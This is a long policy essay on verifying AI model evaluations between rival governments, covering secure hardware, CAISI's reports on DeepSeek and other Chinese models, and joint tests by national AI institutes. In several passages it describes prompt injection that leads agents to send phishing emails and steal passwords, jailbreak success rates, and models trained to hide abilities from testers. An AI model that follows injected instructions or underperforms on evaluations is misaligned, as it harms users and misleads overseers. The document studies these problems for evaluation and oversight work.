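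Iran may be hiding its uranium, or it may fear that showing it to inspectors would tell the United States and Israel where to bomb. Iran could refuse inspection for either reason, so its refusal is weak evidence of which one it has. UNMOVIC's staffing rules would not help much, because even an inspector loyal only to the International Atomic Energy Agency has to report what he finds, and the agency shares its reports with member states that include Iran's enemies. The Associated Press had seen the agency's confidential November report by the day it was sent to member states.

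### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control agreements are uncommon. They say an agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but that monitoring can also reveal secrets that make a country easier to attack. If exposing cheating requires more access than a country can safely allow, there will be no agreement, even if both sides would prefer fewer weapons.

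Iraq is one of their cases, and the overlap between Saddam Hussein's guards and the guards of his weapons shows why.

The trade-off could be severe for AI. A tester with full access to a model could copy the model itself by copying its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The tester also has secrets to protect, because its detailed questions about making a biological weapon might teach the developer something dangerous.

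Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. With current methods, letting a rival check a country's AI work would take so much openness that it could harm the country's national security and help the rival catch up. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each side had kept its promises could avoid this. But Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust, and UNSCOM's history tends to support that view.

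### Ways to test a model without exposing it

One proposal is to build a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors there could repeat some of the computing work a developer had declared, to check that the developer was not secretly training a large model. The same building could presumably host tests of finished models. Its security could rely largely on familiar methods, such as guards, cameras and searching people as they leave. The difficulty is getting two rivals to trust the same building, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

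Secure processors would replace some of this trust in people with trust in hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only programs both sides have approved. The developer could load its model and the tester its questions without either seeing the other's material. Nvidia, the American chip designer, already offers a version of this on its AI chips.

Petrie and colleagues go further and propose using the hardware itself as a neutral verifier. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could confirm, for example, that a model had used less than an agreed amount of computing power in training, without revealing the exact figure. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and could also destroy the chip. The design would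 be public so that every government could examine it.

A public design does not prove that a particular chip was built to match it. UNSCOM presumably knew what its camera system was supposed to do, but did not know about the antennas reportedly hidden inside it. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all sides to be able to monitor how the devices are made. Spies might also exploit software updates. The devices might have to install new software every three months to keep working, and whoever wrote that software could change what the devices did. A group of states could control the updates jointly, but a government outside the group would still depend on chips that other countries could reprogram.

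### One test from start to finish

Suppose an American company says its new model cannot break into the control systems of a power grid, and China wants to check. A test based on these proposals might work as follows.

**Choosing the test.** The two sides agree on the kind of hacking tasks, the scoring program, the pass mark and what the machine will report. China has to trust that the tasks cover the skills that matter, and it would probably keep them secret as a held-out benchmark. The company then has to accept tasks it cannot see, but it can protect itself by inspecting the program that runs them and limiting what it may release. Both sides should also agree to release the result whatever it is, or the company could suppress a bad one.

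To prepare the machine, engineers from both sides inspect the hardware and install the approved software. China has to trust chips that an American company probably designed. It could buy a large batch, take apart a random sample and use the rest. This would make sabotage riskier but might not expose a very subtle change.

**Loading the model.** The company loads an encrypted copy of the model, and the secure processor calculates its fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one weight. This identifies the model under test but does not show that the company's customers or the American armed forces use the same one. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the weights and code match those used in training or in service. China would therefore also need trustworthy hardware in the company's ordinary data centres, and some assurance that there were no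 secret ones. The comparison should cover any safety filters and tools used with the model, because they can greatly change what it does.

**Running the tasks.** The model attempts the tasks inside the sealed environment, and the approved program scores its answers there. Each side must trust that the other cannot break in. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Large models run on many chips at once, and Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the secure systems then available did not protect work spread across chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would protect it.

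The processor reports only whether the model scored below the pass mark, and adds a digital signature that others can check. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, so a thousand tests would release only 1,000 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each, which takes up 8 trillion bits. Washington might still prefer that Beijing did not know how well the model could hack. Both sides also have to trust that nobody has extracted the processor's secret signing key, because a thief could use it to sign false results.

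If the result is published, other governments can check the signature, but they have to trust the hardware and the two countries that chose the test. They cannot see the tasks or the answers, so they could not find an error like the wrongly sorted times in the OAS's Bolivian analysis. Publishing the scoring program would help, and so would releasing retired tasks that aren't dangerous. A health ministry would learn nothing about whether the model's medical advice is safe, because neither country had asked about it.

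### Readiness and hidden abilities

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of secure-processor testing to be available soon. They thought one version of the guarantee processor could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. But they expected most of the methods in their report, which covers much more than testing models, to need years of research. Petrie and colleagues were confident some version of their design would work, though they expected early versions to be less secure.

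Physical inspections could begin without any new technology, with inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to check that they stay there. Scher and Thiergart see such access as a substitute for technology that is not ready. It may be the most practical way to start, but it brings back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors have to see more when machines can check less.

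Even perfect hardware would not stop a developer from hiding a model's abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests resistant to this "a very difficult open problem". The guarantee processor might be able to show that the developer had not trained its model to do badly on tests, but it would be hard to do this without revealing the developer's training methods. They add that it is difficult to list every dangerous ability in advance, so a model could also pass because nobody had thought to test for a dangerous ability it has.

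Suppose China thinks the American model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models that perform at full ability, and no safe model fails. A pass should lower China's estimate to about 9%. But if half of all dangerous models have been trained to pass, it should lower the estimate only to about 35%. The signature on the result would be genuine in both cases. A failed test would be much more convincing, because few developers have a reason to make a model look more dangerous than it is.

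People who worked on a model may know things that no test would reveal. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note strong precedents for them. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's military industries. In 1995 he defected to Jordan and talked to the UN, and inspectors then questioned Iraq's statements more closely. An AI agreement could let inspectors interview a developer's engineers in private and protect those who reported cheating. But engineers also know trade secrets, so the two sides would have to agree on which questions inspectors could ask.

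## The US government's tests of DeepSeek

A sealed test like that would need American and Chinese cooperation. For now the US testing centre examines Chinese models on its own, which is easy because Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models. The centre reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and again in May 2026. The first report came with a politician's attack on Chinese AI. In the second, the centre took more care to be fair and found something to praise.

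### The September 2025 report

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first report. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

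The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, but the size of the gap varied a great deal. The table shows this using a December 2025 CAISI report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which included scores for most of the same models. It gives the percentage of tasks solved on six of the report's eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
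|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 was far behind at hacking, almost level on general knowledge, and 11 points ahead of Opus 4 at maths. It also beat gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models that anyone can download, on six of the eight benchmarks. Lutnick's summary fits the hacking scores much better than the other results.

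NIST also listed cost as a DeepSeek weakness. It based that claim on one American model, GPT-5 mini, which did about as well as V3.1 for 35% less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This comparison doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper.

The security results matter more to the health ministry. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. R1-0528 was also easy to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests it should refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, it responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared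 with 8% for the American models.

The jailbreaking result is more informative than the hijacking result because it gives both rates. A model that is 12 times more likely to be hijacked than another might be hijacked 12% of the time compared with 1% for the other, or 60% compared with 5%, and a ministry would want to know which.

The political result has a similar problem. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates behind this claim for one set of questions. V3.1 followed the party's line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The gap was about fourfold or more in Chinese but about twofold in English.

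Later results suggest that language matters even more for some models. On an expanded set of questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry in Cairo would learn little from the Chinese figure about the answers its own callers would get. Because the test uses only the party's talking points, it also cannot detect whether American models repeat Washington's.

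### What outsiders could repeat

Anyone with enough computing power can download the DeepSeek models and run public benchmarks such as GPQA and Cybench on them. The closed American models are harder to check because an outsider needs the developer's permission to use them, and the developer can change or withdraw them.

Some of the 19 benchmarks were private ones that the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies. A critic without the centre's materials could write new malicious emails and try them on R1-0528 to check the hijacking result. That would show whether the model is easy to hijack but would not reproduce the twelvefold difference.

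CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a model from another Chinese developer, shows the balance between public and private tests more clearly. Eight of the nine main benchmarks for general ability and hacking skill were public. The hijacking test and the sets of malicious questions about hacking and biology were private. Keeping the biology questions secret is sensible, since they might help somebody make a weapon. But because these tests are private, outsiders can check the capability scores far more easily than most of the safety findings.

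### The May 2026 report

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the day after the White House accused Chinese companies of extracting knowledge from American models on a large scale. The centre published its evaluation about a week later. A sceptical government could easily see the accusation and the evaluation as parts of the same campaign, but the report is more careful than its timing might suggest.

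CAISI (2026) says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which would have kept it from picking the ones on which V4 did badly. Readers have to take its word for this unless it published the list beforehand. CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A faulty installation is therefore an unlikely explanation for V4's bad scores elsewhere, though a multiple-choice test can't rule out problems with the software used for longer tasks.

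The report also found that V4 was cheap to use. The centre looked for an American model that was about as good and not much more expensive per token (a short piece of text), and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. V4 cost more than GPT-5.4 mini for new input but less for output and much less for repeated input, so the cheaper choice depends on the task.

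This finding deserves more trust than the 2025 criticism of DeepSeek's prices, because a hostile evaluator's praise is stronger evidence than its criticism. But the May report covered only ability and cost, so the ministry would not learn from it whether V4 was as easy to hijack or jailbreak as the older models.

### How the centre turns scores into one number

The centre combined the scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

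chance = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% for easier tasks and falls towards zero for harder ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with each of five subject areas counting equally.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, δ, so the more able model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

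The centre reports ability on a scale where each extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's (3^(460/200)). The centre's July report on GLM-5.2 describes the scale as 400 points for a tenfold change, which gives about 14 times instead, so the tripling was evidently a rounded figure.

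Twelve times the odds does not mean solving 12 times as many tasks, as these examples show.

| Task | V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 40% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 99% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of the hard and easy tasks, V4 would score about 48% and GPT-5.5 about 69%. On the easy tasks alone, their scores would be nearly the same.

The centre gives each rating a margin of error of 28 points. Combining the two margins, and assuming the errors are independent, gives GPT-5.5 an advantage of between 10 and 16 times. This range does not include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

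A single rating also doesn't show what each model is good at. Opus 4.6 was rated 999, well above V4, yet V4 did better on all three maths benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. Only one of the nine benchmarks the centre ran on V4 tested abstract reasoning, where V4 did poorly, so that benchmark counted as much as the three maths benchmarks together. The July report's scores leave out abstract reasoning, so ratings from the two reports may not be directly comparable.

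### Two months behind or eight

The centre concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, because it performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

The centre's own scores show how this can happen. Each figure in the next table is a simple average of the percentages it reported.

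| Benchmarks averaged | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in maths, two in science and SWE-Bench Verified | 92 | 87 | 88 |
| One each in hacking, converting software and abstract reasoning | 76 | 56 | 41 |

Someone who published only one row could truthfully report either that V4 had caught up with Opus 4.6, using the first row, or that it was far behind, using the second. All three models score close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks in the first row, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

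DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 roughly three to six months behind the leading models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The two-month estimate is the centre's reading of DeepSeek's benchmark results. The company and the centre therefore disagree over whether the gap is three to six months or eight. The British institute's estimate for V4 and GLM-5.2, which covers only hacking skill, was four to seven months.

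DeepSeek's admission is good evidence that V4 was behind, since the company had reason to claim otherwise. The length of the lag also matters politically. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took V4's shortcomings as a sign that American limits on chip sales to China were working. The Commerce Department both restricts those sales and runs the testing centre. A longer lag makes its policy look more successful, so Beijing has a reason to question the centre's estimate even if nobody adjusted it.

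### Why held-out benchmarks are hard to check

Developers may train on public benchmark tasks on purpose, or by accident because the tasks can appear in text they collect from the internet. In May the centre guarded against this with two held-out benchmarks. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles that its owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, had shown to few outsiders. The centre built the other benchmark, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

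V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, only 7 points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench it scored 44%, 34 points below GPT-5.5. The gap may be wider on PortBench because V4 learned from SWE-Bench's public tasks or very similar ones, or because PortBench tests a different and apparently harder kind of work. Training on public tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 also did badly on the centre's public hacking benchmark, where the centre estimated its score from a sample of the tasks. A better test would use new tasks that closely match the public ones and check whether V4's score falls more than its rivals'.

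DeepSeek cannot check whether some of PortBench's tasks are broken or whether the scoring program rejects correct answers, because it does not have the files. In Bolivia, critics found the wrongly sorted times only after the OAS had posted its data.

In its July tests, the centre ran the Chinese models on its own servers but sent questions to the American models through their developers' online services. The questions therefore reached computers run by or for OpenAI and Anthropic but were never seen by DeepSeek or Z.ai. There is no evidence that either American company kept the questions or trained on them, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask how the centre can be sure they did not.

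The centre could answer some of these doubts without publishing its live tasks. Before testing, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the benchmark, which would let others check later that nobody had swapped the tasks after seeing the results. It could release old tasks once it had replaced them, so critics could judge their quality. An outside body that both countries accepted could also inspect a random sample of the tasks. The sealed tests described in the previous section would go further but, unlike a fingerprint, they need special hardware.

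Chinese evaluations of American models offer another check. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched a platform in 2025 that compares the risks of leading models from both countries. These evaluations are most useful when they cover the same models and public tasks as the American tests. If an American and a Chinese evaluator found that V4 was equally easy to jailbreak, a third government would have much less reason to worry about either one's motives. But Chinese evaluators depend on American companies for access to their closed models, while the US testing centre can test V4 without permission.

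### Who controls the centre

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, lists the centre's official duties. They include evaluating "adversary" systems, working with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and helping ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A ministry that received one of the centre's reports would be hearing from a body whose job includes influencing how that ministry regulates American products.

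The rules on publication were uneven from the start. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). The centre still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July.

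That report contained praise as well as criticism. The centre found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. For the maths tests, the centre used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, the developer, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It criticised GLM-5.2 for answering more sensitive biology questions than American models did. The report also included several American models' scores, though only for comparison.

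Publishing results mainly for one country's models can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose the centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds serious faults in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, a ministry will see four faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones.

The centre had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the centre might soften or suppress findings to please technology companies.

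The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It also declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

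Some people told ABC News that bringing the centre closer to the White House could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence matters because testing will not make models safer if nobody in power listens to the results. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. More money would probably make the centre better at finding faults, but it would not reassure a foreign government that the White House lets the centre report the faults it finds in American models. The centre would gain more credibility abroad from a fixed budget, a director with a protected term and a rule that it publishes its results on every country's models.

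### The US–China dialogue

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

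On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to use their talks to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May he had described the talks in terms that Beijing was unlikely to see as reciprocal. He told CNBC that they would probably not be happening if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into AI rules and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

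Progress seemed slow. On the day of Bessent's speech, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said technical-level talks had taken place but there was nothing to announce (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later, the November talks were still to come, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

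Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, while Trump spoke of cooperation on "super intelligence" (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous".

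It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned it, though officials could have met without announcing it. If the two governments discuss testing, they could begin with models both can download, such as gpt-oss and V4 Pro. They could each run the same public benchmarks on these models and compare the answers, without revealing a closed model or a secret task.

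## Joint AI tests by national institutes

In 2024, three friendly governments ran the same benchmark on the same model and got different scores. Their institutes belong to a network that began that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members dropped "safety" from the name after talks in San Diego in late 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

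China and India are not members. Most members are American allies or close partners, so their joint tests are better evidence of how friendly institutes work together than of how to win over a sceptical government.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions that cannot be answered from the text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores.

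| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (% correct) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to how a program picked the final answer out of the text. For example, a program that takes the last number it finds would read "She earns $18 a day, 7 days a week" as an answer of 7.

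The reading scores differed for another reason, and nobody had made a mistake. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions. The other two gave it basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The F1 score gives partial credit, using precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

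F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "King William" and the model writes "William", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67.

The American score was more than nine points above the British one, a wider gap than the seven points between DeepSeek's V4 and GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark that the US testing centre used. An institute that wanted a foreign model to look weak could put less effort into its instructions for the model and still publish accurate numbers. The three institutes could explain their differences because they shared their code and logs with each other, but a hostile institute may never show either to the developer.

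The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Marking answers in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members presented it in Paris in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes summarises the exercise in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues describe the method and results in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

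The institutes chose two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. They put up to 699 prompts to each model in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones on slightly different computing set-ups. Another AI model marked all the answers, and then people at the institutes did too.

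The human markers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and none was more than about 15% behind. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored lower than several other languages.

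The AI marker was unreliable in some languages. It disagreed with human markers about 19% of the time in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, and more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Often the model under test had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI marker accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, when a prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model listed practical steps along with some legal cautions. The AI marker passed this answer, but the human marker failed it.

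Human markers brought their own assumptions to the tests. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer made sense as tests of misuse. A government in the region could reasonably want its own people to mark the answers.

Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model got which score, and they base most results on a single run. These choices are defensible because the researchers were trying to improve testing methods, but the results would be little help to a ministry choosing between Mistral and Gemma.

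### Testing AI agents

The July 2025 exercise, the Network's largest, tested AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The United States took no part, although the hacking tests used software from its testing centre.

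In the tests for fraud and leaks, Singapore ran two unnamed models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored malicious instructions hidden in something it read, or completed a harmless task safely. The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%.

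A failure did not always mean harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools, and technical failures were common even in English. Incompetence could also raise scores. The smaller model's pass rate on the sensitive-information tasks was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's markers thought this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improve.

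Two AI models marked the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human markers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the language and the AI marker. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI markers classed the request as harmless.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. They made ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one set of runs, the better model solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks but only 11% of those in Cybench. Letting the models process 5 million tokens of text instead of 2.5 million hardly helped.

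Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one InterCode task were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's.

The write-up also has errors. In their key findings, Seah and colleagues name the wrong model as the one that did worse when the testers made its output more random. The larger model's English pass rate on fraud and leaks is 57% in Canada's section but 60% in France's, perhaps because the sections counted unclassifiable answers differently. These errors are minor, and readers can find them because the institutes published so much detail.

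The Network had published no further joint exercise by October 2026. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, Singapore and South Korea have tested whether agents leak data, without the other members, since the last joint exercise.

### The 2026 guidance on comparable results

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is voluntary advice for outside evaluators on tests in which a program or an AI model marks the answers.

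Under the guidance, evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring rules and markers, but they can vary the instructions they give each model depending on the purpose of the test. They should give every model the same prompt if they want to know how well that prompt works, but find the instructions that suit each model if they want to know what it can do at its best. The American team's greater effort to get the best out of Llama explains the reading scores in the 2024 pilot.

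Tuning instructions to the test questions can inflate a score, so evaluators should keep separate questions for the final result. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, then 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. This makes the final score less precise, especially for a small institute with few questions. If it keeps 50 of its 200 questions for the final test and the model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, compared with 5.5 if it had used all 200. A nine-point gap between two such institutes could easily be due to chance. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, and an institute with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

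Evaluators should run each question several times, report the uncertainty and check a sample of the AI marker's decisions against human ones. They should record the exact model version, the company that served it and every setting, and keep the full logs. If their early results differ a lot from the developer's published score, they should find out why, because a badly configured copy of a model can perform worse than the original.

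These rules are sensible and would probably have prevented much of the confusion in the pilot. But the guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, how to write new tests or how to interpret results. Most of the Network's own joint work therefore falls outside it, because the multilingual exercise tested safeguards and the 2025 exercise tested agents. Many of the practices apply to agents too, and the members plan to cover agents next.

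Canada's institute has argued separately for as much openness as possible, except for dangerous material such as data on biological weapons. Such a rule would help a sceptical government more than a promise that logs exist, because an institute can keep logs without letting critics see them.

### What Kenya and other members contributed

Kenya is the Network's only African member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of all three exercises and notes what each institute did. The table groups the members by their documented roles.

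| Documented role | Members |
|---|---|
| Helped to lead all three exercises and ran models in each | Britain and Singapore |
| Helped to lead one exercise and ran models in it | Japan and the United States |
| Never led, but designed new parts and ran models | Australia (which ran models twice), France and South Korea |
| Ran models once, but neither led nor designed new parts | The European Union |
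| Designed new parts once, with no record of running models | Kenya |
| Translated, marked or analysed only | Canada |

In the multilingual exercise, Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Swahili answers. In the agent exercise, they wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, built the simulated tools for them and translated the whole set into Swahili. Some of the tasks involved M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, which Singapore's translators replaced with an Indian equivalent in the Hindi version. Kenya's ten tasks were used in every language but made up only about 6% of the total. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis.

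Money does not fully explain this division of labour. Canada is rich, yet it has no recorded model runs either. It mainly translated, marked and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents cannot show whether Kenya or Canada chose these roles or had no alternative. Some model runs may also have gone unrecorded.

The exercises seem to have no published budget. Singapore presumably paid for the computing on its platform, and each government probably paid its own staff. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but public records don't show that it has its own computing power.

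### Whether capacity-building earns trust or creates dependence

The joint exercises do not yet provide evidence that a government trusts tests more if its own staff helped to run them, as supporters of capacity-building expect. Nobody appears to have asked Kenyan officials what they thought of foreign tests before and after their institute took part. No government is publicly known to have bought, dropped or restricted a model because of a joint result. This is unsurprising, since the institutes kept many of the models anonymous and cared more about methods than verdicts. France's institute now advises evaluators with few resources to decide first which decision a test will inform, which would be a good rule for the next joint exercise.

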